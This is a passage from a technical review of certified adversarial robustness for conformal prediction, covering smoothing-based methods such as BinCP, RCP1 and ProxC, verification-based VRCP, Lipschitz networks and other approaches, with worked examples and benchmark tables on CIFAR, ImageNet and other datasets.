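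Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on Cora-ML, a network of research papers linked by citations, where the task is to predict each paper's subject. The setting was easy because the defender had the clean graph during training, so a model could in principle achieve perfect robustness by memorizing it. In practice, new papers keep arriving, and because a graph network passes information along the links, a perturbed new paper can also change the scores of the calibration papers. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski leave this harder case open.

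### The share of copies within a threshold

The bound in CAS combines many shares, one for each cut point. BinCP (binarized conformal prediction), by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, needs only one. For each label, it records only whether each noisy copy of the input scores at or below a threshold τ, and it includes the label in the prediction set if at least a share p of the copies do.

The defender can fix p and calibrate τ, or the reverse. With p fixed at 0.6, the method has four steps.

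1. For each calibration example, score the true label on many noisy copies.
2. Find the lowest value that at least 60% of these scores do not exceed.
3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these values as τ.
4. For a new image, admit each label for which at least a share p′ of the noisy copies score at or below τ.

Without an attacker, p′ is simply p. The value found in step 2 is itself a nonconformity score, so the usual rank argument applies, however few copies the defender draws. To protect against attacks, the defender lowers the required share to

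p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

With p = 0.6, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the required share falls to about 0.40. On the clean image, the true label reaches a share of at least 0.6 with probability at least 1−α. No attack in the ball can then push that share below 0.40, so the label stays in the set.

The formula does not depend on the image, the label or the network, so one calculation certifies the whole procedure, whereas CAS needs a separate bound for every calibration example. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove that certifying each calibration example or each test label would give the same sets. The proof requires the lower bound to be the inverse of the upper bound, which is true of Gaussian, uniform and sparse smoothing.

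Suppose τ is 0.70. On an attacked photograph of the dog, the cat label scores at most 0.70 on 70% of the noisy copies, the dog label on 48%, the fox label on 15% and the rabbit label on 4%. A required share of 0.60 would admit only the cat label. The lowered share of 0.40 also admits the dog label, but not the fox or rabbit labels.

Because only the yes-or-no answers matter, the scores don't have to lie between 0 and 1, as they must for RSCP and CAS. A defender could use the network's logits directly, although on CIFAR-10 these gave larger sets than HPS.

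### Counting takes fewer copies than averaging

The number of yes answers among N independent copies follows a binomial distribution, so the defender can use the Clopper–Pearson interval to calculate exactly which true shares are compatible with the count, instead of using a general inequality such as Hoeffding's. The interval's upper limit is the largest true share at which a count this low or lower has a probability above the chosen failure probability. The lower limit is the smallest true share at which the same holds for a count this high or higher.

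The gain over Hoeffding's inequality is greatest when the share is near 0 or 1. If the result is yes for all 150 copies and the failure probability is 0.001, the lower limit for the true share is 0.955, compared with 0.848 from Hoeffding's inequality. If it is yes for 90 copies, the lower limits are much closer, about 0.47 and 0.45.

BinCP makes this correction twice, once in calibration and once for the test image. Both lower the share that the defender has to observe before admitting a label. The table shows the effect for p = 0.6 and r/σ = 0.5 if each bound may fail with probability 0.001:

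| Noisy copies | Observed share required, Hoeffding | Observed share required, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Exact shares | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With 150 copies, Clopper–Pearson still excludes the fox at 15%, but Hoeffding's inequality does not. The real method needs slightly wider margins because it divides one failure probability among all calibration examples and labels. The margins widen most on datasets with many labels, such as ImageNet.

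On CIFAR-10, the sets from CAS grow quickly once the defender uses fewer than about 2,000 copies, whereas BinCP gives usable sets with about 150. BinCP's sets are also smaller when both methods use 2,000. These are the average sizes with the HPS score and σ = 0.25:

| r | CAS, 90% target | BinCP, 90% target | CAS, 95% target | BinCP, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 4.08 | 2.83 |
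| 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 6.75 | 3.30 |
| 0.37 | 3.87 | 2.86 | 9.66 | 3.89 |
| 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 9.95 | 4.56 |

Later results from Zargarbashi and colleagues imply that reducing the number of copies to 150 enlarges BinCP's sets, to about 3.1 labels at r = 0.25, compared with 2.4 here. BinCP is also less affected than CAS when the network was trained with a different amount of noise than the defender uses. With training noise of 0.12, smoothing noise of 0.25 and r = 0.25, CAS returned all ten labels and BinCP returned 6.3, still far more than with matching noise.

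Voráček (2024) notes in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that Clopper–Pearson intervals are the shortest a deterministic rule can give, but are wider than necessary because N copies allow only N+1 different counts. With 100 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the interval for the lower limit contains every true share above 0.93, whatever the count. Voráček adds a random number that interpolates between neighbouring counts and proves that the resulting intervals are the best possible.

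Fixing the number of copies in advance also wastes model runs. But a defender who checked after every copy whether the answer was clear would risk an error each time, and the total risk could far exceed the allowed failure probability. Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that all hold at once, however long the sampling continues. A simple construction updates the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and allows the k-th update a failure probability of α/(k(k+1)). These amounts add up to α, which is now the total failure probability. Voráček developed the technique for ordinary classification certificates, but BinCP also depends on whether a share reaches a fixed level. For the rabbit, at 4%, a few dozen copies could be enough.

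### Exact shares for ℓ1 attacks

For attacks limited in the ℓ1 norm, BinCP can avoid sampling error by using smoothing noise that takes only a few values. The defender can then run the model with every noise value and compute the exact share. An attack of size r lowers a share by at most r/(2λ), where λ sets the width of the noise. With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a required share of 0.60 becomes 0.35.

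Gaussian smoothing with radius r also protects against ℓ1 attacks of size r, because the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball. But on CIFAR-10, the exact method gave clearly smaller sets at every radius that Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested. The exact method doesn't extend to ℓ2 attacks.

### Certifying coverage with one noisy copy

CAS and BinCP estimate something about each image, so they have to run the model many times on it. RCP1 (robust conformal prediction with one sample), which Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates nothing about individual images. It adds noise once to every calibration image and once to the test image, then runs ordinary split conformal prediction on the noisy images. To protect against attacks, the defender only has to calibrate at a higher level:

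1 − α′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1−α) + r/σ )

With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, calibrating at about 96.3% guarantees 90% coverage under attack. With 99 calibration examples, the threshold becomes the 97th smallest score instead of the 90th. Calibrating at 90% guarantees only about 78% coverage under attack.

The proof treats "the true label enters the set" as a yes-or-no outcome that depends on the noise. Fix the calibration data, their noise and the clean test image, and let β be the probability that fresh noise on the test image leads to a yes. An attack can lower β to no less than

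c(β) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ )

This is BinCP's formula, applied to a coverage probability instead of a share that the defender has measured. But β differs from image to image, and the defender doesn't know it. The rank argument guarantees only that β averages at least 1−α before the attack. That doesn't automatically give a guarantee on average coverage after the attack, because images with different values of β lose different amounts of coverage.

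The missing step is that c is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average:

average of c(β) ≥ c(average of β) ≥ c(1−α)

The function c is convex because its slope rises with β. In the worst case for a small β, the noisy copies that lead to a yes all lie on the far side of the clean image from the attacked one, where noisy copies of the attacked image are rare. As β grows, the yes region has to extend towards the attacked image, so each further percentage point of probability under the clean image adds more probability under the attacked one.

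Suppose that β is 1 for half of the images and 0.8 for the other half, an average of 0.9. An attack with r/σ = 0.5 can't lower β for the first half but can lower it to 0.63 for the second. Average coverage would then be 82%, above the guaranteed 78%. Coverage could fall to 78% only if β were 0.9 for every image. The guarantee is cautious for this reason and because real networks rarely behave like the worst case.

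RCP1 also gives weaker protection than BinCP. In BinCP with exact shares, an attack can't remove the true label if the clean image's set contained it. RCP1 only guarantees that coverage stays high enough on average, so an attack may still make the true label less likely to appear in the set for a particular image.

### How large the sets are, and how long they take

The table gives RCP1's average set sizes for ResNets with σ = 0.5 and 90% target coverage. The last column gives the share of ImageNet sets with at most ten labels.

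| r | Calibration level | CIFAR-10, 10 labels | ImageNet, 1,000 labels | ImageNet sets of ten or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 93.6% | 2.9 | 18 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 3.7 | 34 | 43% |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 5.3 | 98 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 10 | 275 | 12% |

The sets on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.75 are trivial because the calibration set had only about 205 images. With 205 scores, the threshold is finite only for levels up to 205/206, or 99.5%. A larger calibration set would remove this obstacle, although the sets might still be large.

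On ImageNet, RCP1's sets were about as large as those BinCP produced with 64 to 128 copies. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.25, BinCP needed more than 150 copies to produce smaller sets than RCP1 when the noise level was σ = 0.5, but only about 70 when it was σ = 0.25. A defender who can run the model a few hundred times per image gets smaller sets from BinCP, and Zargarbashi and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

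The saving matters most for large models. One pipeline removes the added noise with a diffusion model of 552 million parameters, then classifies the image with a vision transformer of 305 million. On an H100 graphics card, RCP1 takes an estimated 33 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet images this way, compared with 71 minutes for a method that uses 128 copies and 2 hours and 22 minutes for one that uses 256. With RCP1, the large pipeline took far less time than BinCP with a much smaller ResNet, so a defender can use the saved time to run a better model.

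The drawback is that the sets are considerably more random than with BinCP and 150 copies. If a user submits the same photograph twice, the two sets may differ. This doesn't affect average coverage, but a doctor who gets {mole} on one attempt and {mole, melanoma} on the next may not know which to trust.

### Why the noise must be fresh

The proof for RCP1 averages over the noise on the test image, so it requires the attacker to choose the perturbation before the system draws that noise. The proof still holds if the attacker knows the weights, the threshold and even the noise on the calibration images. But if the test noise is a fixed vector v that the attacker knows, the network receives x̃ + v, and the attacker can search for a perturbation that makes the prediction set miss the true label. Smoothing then gives no protection, and coverage can fall well below the guarantee.

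CAS and BinCP also need secret noise when they estimate from a finite number of copies. The exact ℓ1 method does not, because it uses every possible noise value.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states that the system must draw new noise for every query and that the attacker must not know this noise when choosing the perturbation. The system doesn't need a permanently secret seed, and the noise can become public once the system has answered.

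Repeated attempts remain a problem even when each query gets fresh noise. Suppose the true label enters RCP1's set for an attacked image 90% of the time. An attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one miss. If the attacker can choose which answer counts, as when a filter lets a message through after one success, the guarantee for a single query offers little protection.

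### Controlling other kinds of error

Missing the true label is only one kind of error. A system that marks every pixel of a street scene where a pedestrian might be can miss some of the pedestrian and find the rest. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to such cases. It applies to any loss L between 0 and 1 that never increases as a caution setting λ rises, and it chooses the lowest λ for which

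( L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + 1 ) / (n+1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new exchangeable example is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

Zargarbashi and colleagues make conformal risk control robust in the same way as RCP1. They add noise once to each image and replace α with the lower target Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), so that the expected loss stays at or below α under attack. They tested this on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with α = 15% and the loss defined as the share of an object's pixels that the mask misses. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.06, the calibration target falls to about 10%.

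In a single run with 100 calibration images, the robust masks missed 11% of pedestrian pixels and 8% of car pixels. The average pedestrian mask grew from 19% to 25% of the image, although pedestrians occupied only 1.6%. The radius is small, and one run can't show how much the results vary.

### Approving labels with a cheap test

Robust risk control can also reduce the computation needed for certification. A smoothing certificate for an ordinary classifier checks whether any attack in the ball could change the predicted label. According to Voráček, the standard practice is to run the model 100,000 times per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes replacing this check with a proxy certificate, ProxC, which approves a single label rather than producing a prediction set.

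The proxy can simply add noise to the image once and approve the label if the model gives that label a probability above λ. It sometimes approves a label that an attack has changed. ProxC limits how often this happens, averaged over future inputs, to a chosen rate such as 5%.

To set λ, the defender runs the full certificate on a few hundred clean, unlabelled images. If the certificate covers an image, no attack in the ball can change its label, so the proxy can only make mistakes on the remaining images. The defender lowers the target in the same way as for robust risk control, then picks the lowest λ at which the proxy approves few enough of the remaining images to meet it. With a 5% limit, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the target becomes 2.7%, so with 500 calibration images the proxy may approve at most 12 that the certificate didn't cover.

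The certificate runs on clean images, while the proxy later runs on attacked ones. This is valid because the label can change only if the certificate would have failed on the clean original. The defender does not need to find that original at test time.

These are the results for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at r = 0.14:

| Method | Images approved | Model runs to certify | Model runs including the label |
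|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.1% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, with the full certificate for images it rejects | 72.4% | 779 | 829 |

ProxC's certification step takes one run, but the label still comes from a majority vote over 50 noisy copies, so ProxC reduces the total number of runs by a factor of 39, not 1,950. It approved the correct label for 48.5% of images, compared with 56.1% for the full certificate, and its measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. Falling back on the full certificate recovers all the missed approvals, but the number of runs then falls only by a factor of 2.4. The approval rate with this fallback is slightly higher than the full certificate's because it includes some labels that the full certificate would have refused.

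A variant takes the label and the approval from the same noisy copy, so it needs only one model run. Its guarantee applies to the random label from that copy, so it doesn't certify a fixed prediction.

ProxC loses more approvals as the radius grows. At r = 0.5, it approved 29.0% of images, while the full certificate approved 54.7%. At r = 0.75, the target falls to 0.08%, which no calibration set of 500 images can meet, since even zero mistakes count as 1/501, or 0.2%. Running the model more times on each calibration image helps, because the defender can then bound each image's risk separately, without the convexity step. With a vision transformer and 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image, ProxC approved 38.9% of images at r = 0.75, while the full certificate approved 59.8%. Certifying each new image still takes only one run.

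The method also works for text. On a news classification task where the attacker may insert up to three tokens (words or parts of words), the full certificate approved 61.8% of articles and ProxC approved 23.9%.

The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. If the proxy approves 29% of images, the guarantee allows up to 17% of those approvals to be wrong, although measured wrong approvals at r = 0.5 were only 0.26% of all images. The limit holds on average over calibration sets, and one experiment without perturbation exceeded it, at 5.8%. The paper recommends ProxC for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. An attacker who can also choose which clean images to perturb could concentrate on the classes where false approvals are most common.

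## Bounds from network verification and Lipschitz constants

Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so the defender must estimate its behaviour from noisy copies of the input. A defender who has the weights can instead bound how far the outputs can move within the ball. The resulting score bounds have no sampling error, but they may be loose.

### Pushing a ball through a network

A neural network alternates between weighted sums and activation functions. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, one layer at a time.

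A neuron in the first layer computes a sum w·x + b. Over a ball of radius r, this sum can rise or fall by at most r‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ ball, the Euclidean length of w for an ℓ2 ball and the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 ball. For weights 3 and 4, these limits are 7r, 5r and 4r. In later layers, a sum is highest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. ReLU never decreases, so the verifier can apply it to both ends of an interval.

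Take a network with one input and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), output = h₁ − h₂

The output is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 beyond that. Suppose the clean input is 0.5 and the radius is 1, so x lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The true output then lies between 0 and 1. Interval propagation bounds h₁ between 0 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so it bounds the output between −0.5 and 1.5. Neither extreme can occur, because both neurons depend on the same input and interval propagation bounds them separately. For example, an output of 1.5 requires h₁ to be 1.5 and h₂ to be 0, but h₁ is 1.5 only when x is 1.5, and h₂ is then 0.5.

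Linear bound propagation keeps some of this information by placing each neuron's output between two straight lines. If a neuron's sum z can lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l) and the lower line is a·z, with any slope a from 0 to 1. Here the upper line for h₁ is 0.75x + 0.375, and a slope of 0.75 makes the lower line for h₂ 0.75x − 0.75. Subtracting the lower line from the upper line cancels x and shows that the output is at most 1.125. The same method, with a slope of 0.25 for the lower line of h₁, gives a lower bound of −0.125.

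The bounds depend on the choice of slopes. CROWN, a widely used verifier of this kind, usually sets the slope to 1 if the interval extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. In this example, that rule gives −0.5 to 1.5, which is no better than intervals. A slower version, α-CROWN, searches for better slopes.

| Radius | True output | Linear bounds, best slopes | Interval bounds |
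|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.13 to 1.13 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.56 to 1.56 | −1.5 to 2.5 |

At radius 0.25, neither neuron's sum can change sign, so the network is linear within that radius and both methods are exact. As the radius grows, more neurons can switch between zero and a positive value, and the lines that bound each of these neurons' outputs move further apart.

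The bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before. Suppose the next layer applies ReLU to the output above. The true output is never negative, so this ReLU changes nothing. But a verifier whose bounds include −0.5 must treat the neuron as one that might switch, which adds more slack. Large weights also magnify the error. If the next layer triples the output, the excess width of the interval at radius 1 grows from 1 to 3.

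A complete verifier can remove the slack by splitting the problem into cases. The example has three cases (x below 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1), and the network is linear in each. Every neuron that might switch can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that exact verification is NP-hard. Verifiers for larger networks therefore use approximate bounds. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that in ordinary classification, loose bounds lead a verifier to reject robust inputs.

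### VRCP

Jeary and colleagues use these bounds in verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP). Its VRCP-I variant runs the verifier at prediction time, and VRCP-C runs it on the calibration set. With the HPS score, an upper bound on a label's probability gives a lower bound on its score, and vice versa.

Suppose a verifier proves that no logit for the photograph of the dog can move by more than 0.2. The dog's probability rises from 0.32 to at most 0.41, when its own logit rises by 0.2 and the others fall by 0.2, and falls to at least 0.24 in the opposite case. The dog's score therefore lies between 0.59 and 0.76. VRCP-I would include the label because 0.59 is below the threshold of 0.70. If the photograph belonged to the calibration set, VRCP-C would record its score as 0.76.

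For any input, both variants return at least the labels that ordinary conformal prediction would. They work with any verifier whose bounds are valid, and with any norm it supports.

The main tests used small convolutional networks, a 90% coverage target, 4,500 calibration images and 100-step ℓ2 PGD attacks. Jeary and colleagues didn't train the networks to resist attacks. Each network had two linear layers, along with two convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 (76.5% accuracy), three for CIFAR-100 (55.7%) and four for TinyImageNet (29.7%). Each cell below gives coverage under attack and average set size.

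| Dataset | r | Ordinary sets | VRCP-I | VRCP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 0.03 | 87.8%, 1.72 | 98.6%, 4.45 | 99.5%, 5.02 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 0.02 | 89.0%, 6.70 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 98.3%, 23.7 |
| TinyImageNet (200 labels) | 0.02 | 88.6%, 38.2 | 95.8%, 72.5 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

The verification-based sets were smaller than those from RSCP+ with PTT in the same tests. But protecting against the proved worst case made them roughly two to three and a half times as large as the ordinary sets, even though PGD had lowered the ordinary sets' coverage by only one or two percentage points. A stronger attack might lower coverage further, which would explain part of this difference, and loose bounds might explain the rest.

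Under an ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 with radius 0.001, ordinary conformal prediction had 87.2% coverage with an average of 1.74 labels per prediction set. VRCP-I reached 94.7% with 2.26 labels, and VRCP-C reached 93.1% with 2.34. The radius is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 colour scale, and about 1/31 of the 8/255 radius common in research on attacks. Jeary and colleagues didn't test ℓ1 attacks, although VRCP covers them.

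Verification was slower than smoothing on both CIFAR datasets. With α-CROWN, bounding one image took about 0.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.09 seconds for a smoothed score. At 7.2 seconds per image, VRCP-C needs nine hours to process the CIFAR-100 calibration set. On TinyImageNet, verification with CROWN, which needs less computation, took 0.2 seconds, and smoothing took 0.24.

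### Intervals for numerical predictions

For regression, VRCP uses conformalized quantile regression. Instead of one number, the network predicts a low and a high quantile, f_low(x) and f_high(x). With a 90% target these are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answer. The score is

s(x, y) = max( f_low(x) − y, y − f_high(x) )

It is negative when y lies between the two quantiles and positive when y lies outside. The prediction interval runs from f_low(x) − q to f_high(x) + q, so its width can vary between inputs.

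VRCP-I replaces f_low with its lowest value in the ball and f_high with its highest. Suppose the network predicts quantiles of 2 and 6, and q is 0.5. The ordinary interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5. If the verifier's lower bound on f_low is 1.8 and its upper bound on f_high is 6.1, the robust interval runs from 1.3 to 6.6. VRCP-C instead computes each calibration example's score using the verifier's upper bound on f_low and lower bound on f_high.

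Jeary and colleagues tested this on three simulated worlds in which agents move around landmarks. In Adversary, two agents try to reach a goal while avoiding an opponent. In Spread, three agents cooperate to stay close to the landmarks. In Push, an opponent tries to keep an agent away from a landmark. A three-layer ReLU network uses the starting positions to predict the total reward over five steps. The researchers attacked it with single gradient steps in an ℓ∞ ball and computed the bounds with CROWN. Each cell gives coverage and average interval length.

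| Task | r | Ordinary intervals | VRCP-I | VRCP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 0.01 | 87.1%, 0.480 | 92.8%, 0.605 | 91.0%, 0.534 |
| | 0.02 | 83.4%, 0.484 | 95.1%, 0.673 | 92.3%, 0.606 |
| | 0.04 | 74.5%, 0.490 | 98.5%, 0.855 | 96.6%, 0.806 |
| Spread | 0.01 | 86.4%, 0.595 | 92.9%, 0.690 | 90.8%, 0.663 |
| | 0.02 | 83.4%, 0.602 | 95.8%, 0.769 | 93.5%, 0.762 |
| | 0.04 | 76.8%, 0.612 | 99.1%, 0.992 | 97.7%, 1.054 |
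| Push | 0.01 | 89.1%, 0.643 | 91.7%, 0.687 | 90.5%, 0.674 |
| | 0.02 | 87.5%, 0.646 | 93.4%, 0.721 | 91.0%, 0.711 |
| | 0.04 | 84.1%, 0.652 | 96.1%, 0.800 | 92.4%, 0.795 |

Unlike on images, VRCP-C usually did better here, with shorter intervals in eight of the nine cases. Robust coverage rises further above the 90% target as the radius grows, partly because the bounds loosen. Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025) found the same on images in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*. When they ran VRCP at larger radii, the sets soon contained every label.

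### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A verifier has to work out the effect of a perturbation separately for each image. The alternative is to build a network whose sensitivity has a known limit everywhere. A network f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs. Finding the exact constant of an existing deep network is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives a valid upper limit, but usually a very loose one. If ten layers can each double a distance, the product is 1,024, even if no input gets stretched by every layer.

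Massena and colleagues therefore use networks that are 1-Lipschitz by design. The training procedure constrains the weights so that no layer can increase an ℓ2 distance. It also keeps the layers close to orthogonal, so they largely preserve distances and the product of their Lipschitz constants is a tighter bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The trained network has ordinary weights and runs as fast as an unconstrained one. Training took 10% to 20% longer in a small benchmark.

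The method, lip-rcp, applies a sigmoid function to each logit instead of using HPS:

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid( (f_y(x) − b) / T )

Here f_y is the label's logit, and b and T are constants that the defender chooses. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so an attack of size r can raise the score by at most

M = L · r / (4T)

With L = 1, r = 0.03 and T = 0.1, M is 0.075. The defender adds M to the threshold and does not have to run a verifier on any image or make noisy copies of it.

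An appendix to the paper gives a tighter bound by shifting the logit by r before applying the sigmoid. The constants b and T then don't affect the sets. If ordinary calibration admits labels with a logit of at least 0.20, the robust set at r = 0.03 admits those with a logit of at least 0.17.

With HPS, by contrast, the defender has to allow for the label's own logit falling while every other logit rises. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.03 and the same 1-Lipschitz network, robust sets averaged 2.38 labels with HPS and 1.72 with the sigmoid score. Without protection, on a standard ResNet-50, HPS gave slightly smaller sets than the sigmoid score (1.09 labels against 1.14).

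### Guaranteed coverage at every radius

The same bound makes it quick to calculate how much coverage ordinary prediction sets keep under attack. With a 1-Lipschitz network, no attack can remove the true label from the set if that label's logit exceeds the ordinary cut-off by more than the radius. Running the network once on each evaluation image therefore gives the guaranteed coverage for every radius, whereas a verifier has to run again for each radius.

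Massena and colleagues also prove an upper limit on coverage, based on the labels that some point in the ball might bring into the set. Both this limit and the corrected lower limit described earlier hold for all radii at once with probability 1−δ. A binomial confidence limit would ordinarily apply to one radius chosen in advance. The proof uses up to m−1 radii for each limit, where m is the number of evaluation examples, and divides δ among them. Coverage changes by at most 1/m between neighbouring radii. The appendix proof includes this 1/m as an extra allowance, but the main theorem omits it. With 5,000 examples, the allowance is only 0.02 percentage points.

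On CIFAR-10, the lower limit was less pessimistic for a 1-Lipschitz network than for a smaller network bounded by CROWN. Massena and colleagues computed the ImageNet limits from 15,000 calibration images and 35,000 evaluation images.

### Results up to ImageNet

Massena and colleagues compared the bounds by running three methods on the same 1-Lipschitz network, which had 10.7 million parameters. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.03, lip-rcp had 92.8% coverage with an average of 1.89 labels per prediction set, and took 10 seconds per run. CAS, with 1,024 noisy copies of each input, had 94.6% coverage with an average of 2.30 labels, and took 2,615 seconds. CROWN ran out of memory.

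On ImageNet with r = 0.02 and a 90% target, lip-rcp returned 111 labels on average, with 97.4% coverage, and took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS on a ResNet-50 returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds. The lip-rcp test used 50,000 images and the CAS test used 500. When lip-rcp was also run with 500 images, it returned 118.5 labels on average.

This comparison doesn't show that smoothing fails on ImageNet. CAS used little noise (σ = 0.04), and Massena and colleagues acknowledge that a better-chosen noise level could improve its results. RCP1 gave sets of about 18 labels at r = 0.12, six times the radius in this comparison. The lip-rcp result shows that deterministic bounds can work on a dataset where Massena and colleagues couldn't run VRCP.

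Limiting a network's sensitivity can reduce its accuracy. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks classified 72.6% of images correctly, and its ordinary sets averaged 2.07 labels, nearly twice as many as the ResNet-50's. The guarantee also covers only ℓ2 attacks. A defender could enclose an ℓ∞ ball in an ℓ2 ball, but on a CIFAR-10 image the ℓ2 radius would have to be 55 times the ℓ∞ radius.

### An attacker limited to known attacks

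Carlevaro and colleagues object that verification protects against perturbations nobody could find in practice. They call such security claims unfalsifiable and propose assuming a weaker attacker. This attacker knows the network's weights but can use only attacks from a list that the defender also has, with the settings it specifies.

The paper's method, PERCP, applies every listed attack to each calibration image and keeps the version with the lowest probability for the true label. It sets the threshold from the scores of these versions, and new inputs need no extra computation. Coverage is then at least 1−α against every attack on the list. The argument is the same as for VRCP-C, but with the worst case taken over the list instead of a ball. The paper's quantile formula omits the usual correction from n to n+1, but with 4,500 calibration images this lowers the guarantee by only about 0.02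 percentage points.

The guarantee doesn't cover attacks missing from the list, even PGD with more steps than the defender tried. Carlevaro and colleagues suggest adding newly discovered attacks and recalibrating, which doesn't require retraining. The claim that certified guarantees are unfalsifiable is also questionable, because a single attack within the ball that pushed true coverage below the target would refute one.

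The paper repeats the main image tests from VRCP, with PGD as the only listed attack. Each cell gives coverage and average set size.

| Dataset | r | Ordinary sets | PERCP | VRCP-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 89%, 1.75 | 90%, 1.67 | 99%, 4.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 88%, 7.82 | 90%, 4.17 | 98%, 25.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.02 | 88%, 35.9 | 91%, 12.3 | 96%, 69.6 |

PERCP's set sizes are hard to accept. Attacking the calibration images can only raise the threshold, and with the same network and test images, a higher threshold can only add labels. Yet PERCP's sets are smaller than the ordinary ones, by about two thirds on TinyImageNet. The conditions must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

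A second experiment used larger radii and networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The list contained PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, plus the Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ2. These are the average set sizes against the strongest listed attack on each image:

| Dataset | Ball | Most robust network | Least robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 1.92 | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.59 | 3.61 |
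| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.08 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 15.4 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.40 | 1,000 |

Coverage was between 90% and 92%, or 100% where the sets contained every label, as expected when the test attacks match the calibration attacks. More robust networks gave smaller sets in five of the six comparisons.

### Checking the classifier against logical rules

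*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) checks the true label's probability against other models to make it harder for an attacker to change. For traffic signs, a main classifier identifies the sign while separate models detect features such as an octagonal shape. One rule is that every stop sign is an octagon. COLEP multiplies the probability of each combination of answers that obeys the rule by e^w, where w is the rule's weight.

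Suppose an attacker makes the main classifier give a speed-limit sign a 0.9 probability of being a stop sign, but the shape model is certain that it isn't an octagon. The corrected probability is

0.9 / (0.1 · e^w + 0.9)

With w = 1.5, the value used in the experiments, this is 0.67. To fool the system completely, the attacker has to fool the shape model too.

To compute a certificate, COLEP first bounds every model's output over the perturbation ball, then calculates how far the corrected probability can move. The first step could use a verifier, but the experiments used randomized smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies. The experiments covered traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and animal photographs, with between 28 and 187 rules. COLEP's certified coverage was higher than RSCP's at ℓ2 radii of 0.125 and 0.25, and much higher at 0.5. Under PGD attacks at radius 0.25, COLEP's measured coverage stayed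 above the 90% target.

The rank argument alone doesn't guarantee how often COLEP's prediction sets contain the true label. COLEP calibrates a separate yes-or-no question for each class, and the argument ensures only that each question gets the right answer on 90% of images. With ten equally common classes, answering "no" every time would satisfy this for every class, yet the set would never contain the true label. The high coverage measured in the tests suggests that this didn't happen there.

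### What the defender must have

VRCP requires access to the network's weights and a network small enough for the verifier. Lip-rcp scales to much larger networks but needs one with a useful Lipschitz constant, which in practice means training the network for that purpose. Standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant, so Lip-rcp can't be used with them or with most current language models. PERCP works with any architecture on which the defender can run the listed attacks. COLEP needs extra models, training labels for the features they detect, and rules that are true of the data.

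VRCP and lip-rcp need no correction for sampling error and no secret noise, and they always return the same set for the same input. A defender who can only query a model, for example through an API, can't use either and has to rely on smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that smoothing gives smaller sets than deterministic methods, but Massena and colleagues found the opposite in tests with ℓ2 radii of 0.02 to 0.03. The smoothing papers mostly report results for radii of 0.12 and above.

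## Calibrating on attacked data and covering most perturbations

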